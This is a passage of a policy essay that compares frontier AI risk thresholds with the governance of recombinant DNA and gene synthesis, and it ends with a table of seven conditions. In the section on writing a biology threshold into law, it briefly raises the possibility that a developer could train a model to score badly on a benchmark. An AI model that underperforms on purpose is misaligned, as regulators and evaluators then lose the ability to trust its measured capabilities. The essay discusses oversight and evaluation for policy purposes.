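Some critics doubt that Asilomar was a good model even for biology. In an anniversary essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut argues that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has eventually produced "reactive distrust". Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) calls the scientists' restraint a speech act, because they took responsibility by announcing their own limits before anyone else could impose any. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework does something similar. The best defence of both is that a public promise gives a government something to enforce, as NIH did in 1976 and California has begun to do.

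Participants at the conference's fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 endorsed 27 separate appeals, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, faults them for failing to produce a joint statement. The 1975 participants had voted on one text about one technique. Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* lists five themes for the 2025 meeting, one of which was AI and biotechnology. Agreement across five themes would have been difficult whatever they were, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether a few AI developers could agree on a scale.

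### Governments' power over developers

NIH could make the scientists' containment levels compulsory because many labs already depended on its funding. AI developers depend mainly on investors and customers, so in this respect they resemble the drug companies that stayed outside the NIH Guidelines.

State law is one substitute for grants as a way to enforce safety rules. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own safety framework. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue, roughly the law's threshold for a large developer. An NIH grantee, by comparison, could lose its whole grant. The European Union has more leverage than California because few developers would want to give up its market.

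The US government could also limit its AI purchases to developers whose determinations an approved third party has checked, much as it now tells grantees to buy DNA from certified suppliers. But a government that uses AI may want fewer restrictions. El Español reports that the United States came to treat Anthropic as a national security risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for war.

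Frontier AI partly meets this condition. Governments have real power over developers but have not used it to set the level at which a model counts as dangerous.

### Evidence and ownership

Developers often revise their thresholds, but not always because of evidence. Anthropic made its largest change, in February 2026, because of what its competitors might do, not because it had found its models were safer than it had thought.

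Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about bacteria. The *E. coli* K-12 that specialists reviewed at Falmouth in 1977 was still the same laboratory strain when NIH exempted most work with it in 1981. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although there were modest gains in intermediate steps (Chan et al.). This result could justify lighter safeguards for those models, but developers have since replaced them with more capable ones. The condition is therefore only partly met, because the thresholds do change but the evidence rarely stays current long enough to show whether to tighten or loosen them.

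Frontier AI does not meet the third condition because no public body owns the thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that 27 countries and the European Union announced in Seoul in May 2024 that they intended to define thresholds before the next summit, in France. That summit took place in February 2025, and the European code published five months later still let each developer decide where its tiers begin.

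Britain is at least paying for some of the expertise a public body would need. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to help prevent people from using AI to build biological weapons. If it later advised on thresholds, companies that had to follow them would have provided up to two-thirds of its funding.

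### Similar frameworks, different levels

Raman and colleagues found that the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic largely agreed on which dangers to cover but had no common scale for deciding when a risk becomes intolerable.

OpenAI's High biological threshold concerns helping novices with known threats, whereas Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns matching world-leading specialists on novel ones. A model could easily reach the first without reaching the second. If one AI developer reports "reached" and another "not reached", a reader therefore cannot tell which has the more dangerous model. By contrast, two DNA suppliers that both screen with a 200-base-pair window are attempting the same task, even if one does it badly.

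Many developers of relevant software are also outside these frameworks. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The survey examined 57 advanced tools more closely, and 61.5 percent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Anyone who downloads such a tool can remove its safeguards, and its developer can no longer monitor how people use it.

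Frontier AI partly meets the fourth condition. A common procedure made gene synthesis screening easier for HHS to adopt. The leading AI companies also follow a common procedure, but they have no common level for a government to adopt with it.

### What an outsider can check

An outside evaluator can give a model questions and tasks, compare the results with those of experts or earlier models, and try to get past its safeguards. If the developer agrees, the evaluator can also study internal data. METR had such access at Anthropic in 2026 but could not determine whether AI progress there had doubled.

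METR was also there by invitation. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a model itself, so a developer could not simply refuse, but the Office's staff would face the same measurement difficulties.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method discussed by Chan and colleagues, could solve part of the problem. They would let a developer prove to outsiders that a particular model had achieved a stated result on a specified test, without revealing the model's weights. The proof would not rule out dangerous abilities that the test had missed, and producing it for a large model would still take a great deal of computing.

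Frontier AI does not meet the fifth condition. The Seoul commitments say that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but METR could not do so with confidence, even with unusually good access. As with gene synthesis screening, voluntary thresholds might last without a reliable way to check for breaches, but penalties would require one.

### "High in biology" as a law

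If a legislature wrote OpenAI's High threshold for biology into law, a developer could not release a model that gave novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological threats unless it had adequate safeguards. A state inspector would then have to determine whether a new model gave novices such assistance.

She would first have to decide what to test. Chan and colleagues explain that a model can become more capable when software lets it plan and use tools, so the result depends on what she connects to it. She would also need to define a novice, since people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners by asking more precise questions. Then she would need a comparison group using the tools of 2021, OpenAI's baseline, although her volunteers would have lived through the years since.

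The result could depend on which task she chose. In a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The trial of laboratory work found no significant improvement in task completion. On a virology troubleshooting test, the best model scored 43.8 percent, against 22.1 percent for virologists answering questions in their own areas. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such results directly, because the studies measured different things. They also report an argument that tests of this kind understate the danger because people exaggerate how much hands-on skill matters.

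Even with a perfectly chosen task, a regulator and a developer could disagree about what counts as "meaningful". Suppose 5 of 100 novices succeed at a harmless laboratory exercise without the model, and 9 of 100 succeed with it. The regulator could say that the model nearly doubled the success rate. The developer could answer that it helped only four people in a hundred, and that even a useless model would produce a gap at least that large in about a third of such trials. With 1,000 people in each group, the same difference in percentages would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But that trial would need 13 times as many participants as the 153-person trial, and the two sides could still disagree about whether four in a hundred is meaningful.

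At present, OpenAI's leaders would decide, advised by a group of employees. Under the new law, an agency would probably make the finding and the developer would challenge it in court. A judge would struggle to choose between two teams of virologists, and might instead ask whether the agency had considered the evidence properly, as a court did in the polyoma case in 1978. The agency would then need a committee like the RAC, with the expertise to choose a test and the authority to interpret it, and that committee would in practice set the threshold.

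An inspector at a P3 laboratory in 1976 had a much easier job. She could check whether air flowed in from the corridor and whether staff opened their cultures inside safety cabinets. She did not have to measure how dangerous an experiment was, because the Guidelines usually assigned its containment level from facts such as the source of the DNA. Two inspectors could agree on what that level required even if it was the wrong level for the experiment.

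Testing a DNA supplier is also fairly simple. If NIST sends a company 500 sequences of concern and the company flags 480, it has detected 96 percent. People can argue about which sequences NIST should choose, but they can do so before the test, and NIST can then send every company the same set.

A legislature could imitate this by setting a maximum score on a biology benchmark. An inspector could check the score in an afternoon, but a high score might mean only that the model had seen similar questions in training, and a developer could train a model to score badly. Raman and colleagues answer such objections by asking for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. That is reasonable, since the Asilomar levels were also guesses. However, a cautious threshold would restrict some harmless models, and the legislature would need to let an agency change the threshold without another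 vote.

### Pressure from lawmakers and competitors

Frontier AI meets the sixth condition, a threat of stricter or conflicting laws. In the Los Angeles Times' *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (2023), a reporter who covered the 1975 conference recalls that the scientists feared stricter rules from Congress. AI companies have less reason to fear federal rules, since the administration has resisted binding ones, but they do face rules that differ from state to state.

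The seventh condition is also met, because leading developers want rules that bind their competitors. Many of them joined a letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the companies' leaders, "They could just stop." But according to the letter, no company or country will slow down alone. Other critics suspect large companies of wanting rules that keep smaller rivals out, a suspicion DNA suppliers have also faced. Not all leading developers want such rules. Meta's chief executive said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

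Frontier AI therefore fully meets only the two conditions that did least to make the older thresholds last.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Gene synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government already has a lever | Met: NIH grants | Met: research grants, though unused until 2024 | Partly met: state fines and European law, which leave the level to the developer |
| Evidence can move the threshold | Met from December 1978 | Partly met: HHS took 13 years to revise its guidance | Partly met: frequent revisions, but evidence dates quickly |
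| A public body owns and revises the text | Met: NIH | Partly met: federal texts alongside the IGSC's own | Not met: each developer owns its thresholds |
| Most of the field already complies | Met, by NIH's account | Met, by the industry's estimates | Partly met: similar frameworks, but different levels |
| An outsider can check | Partly met: laboratories more easily than judgements | Not met until NIST starts testing | Not met: METR could not settle a determination even with internal access |
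| Stricter or conflicting laws threaten | Met from 1975 to about 1978 | Met after 2004 and again from 2021 | Met: state legislation |
| Companies want their rivals bound | Not met: little sign of it | Met by 2026 | Met: leading developers have asked for common rules |
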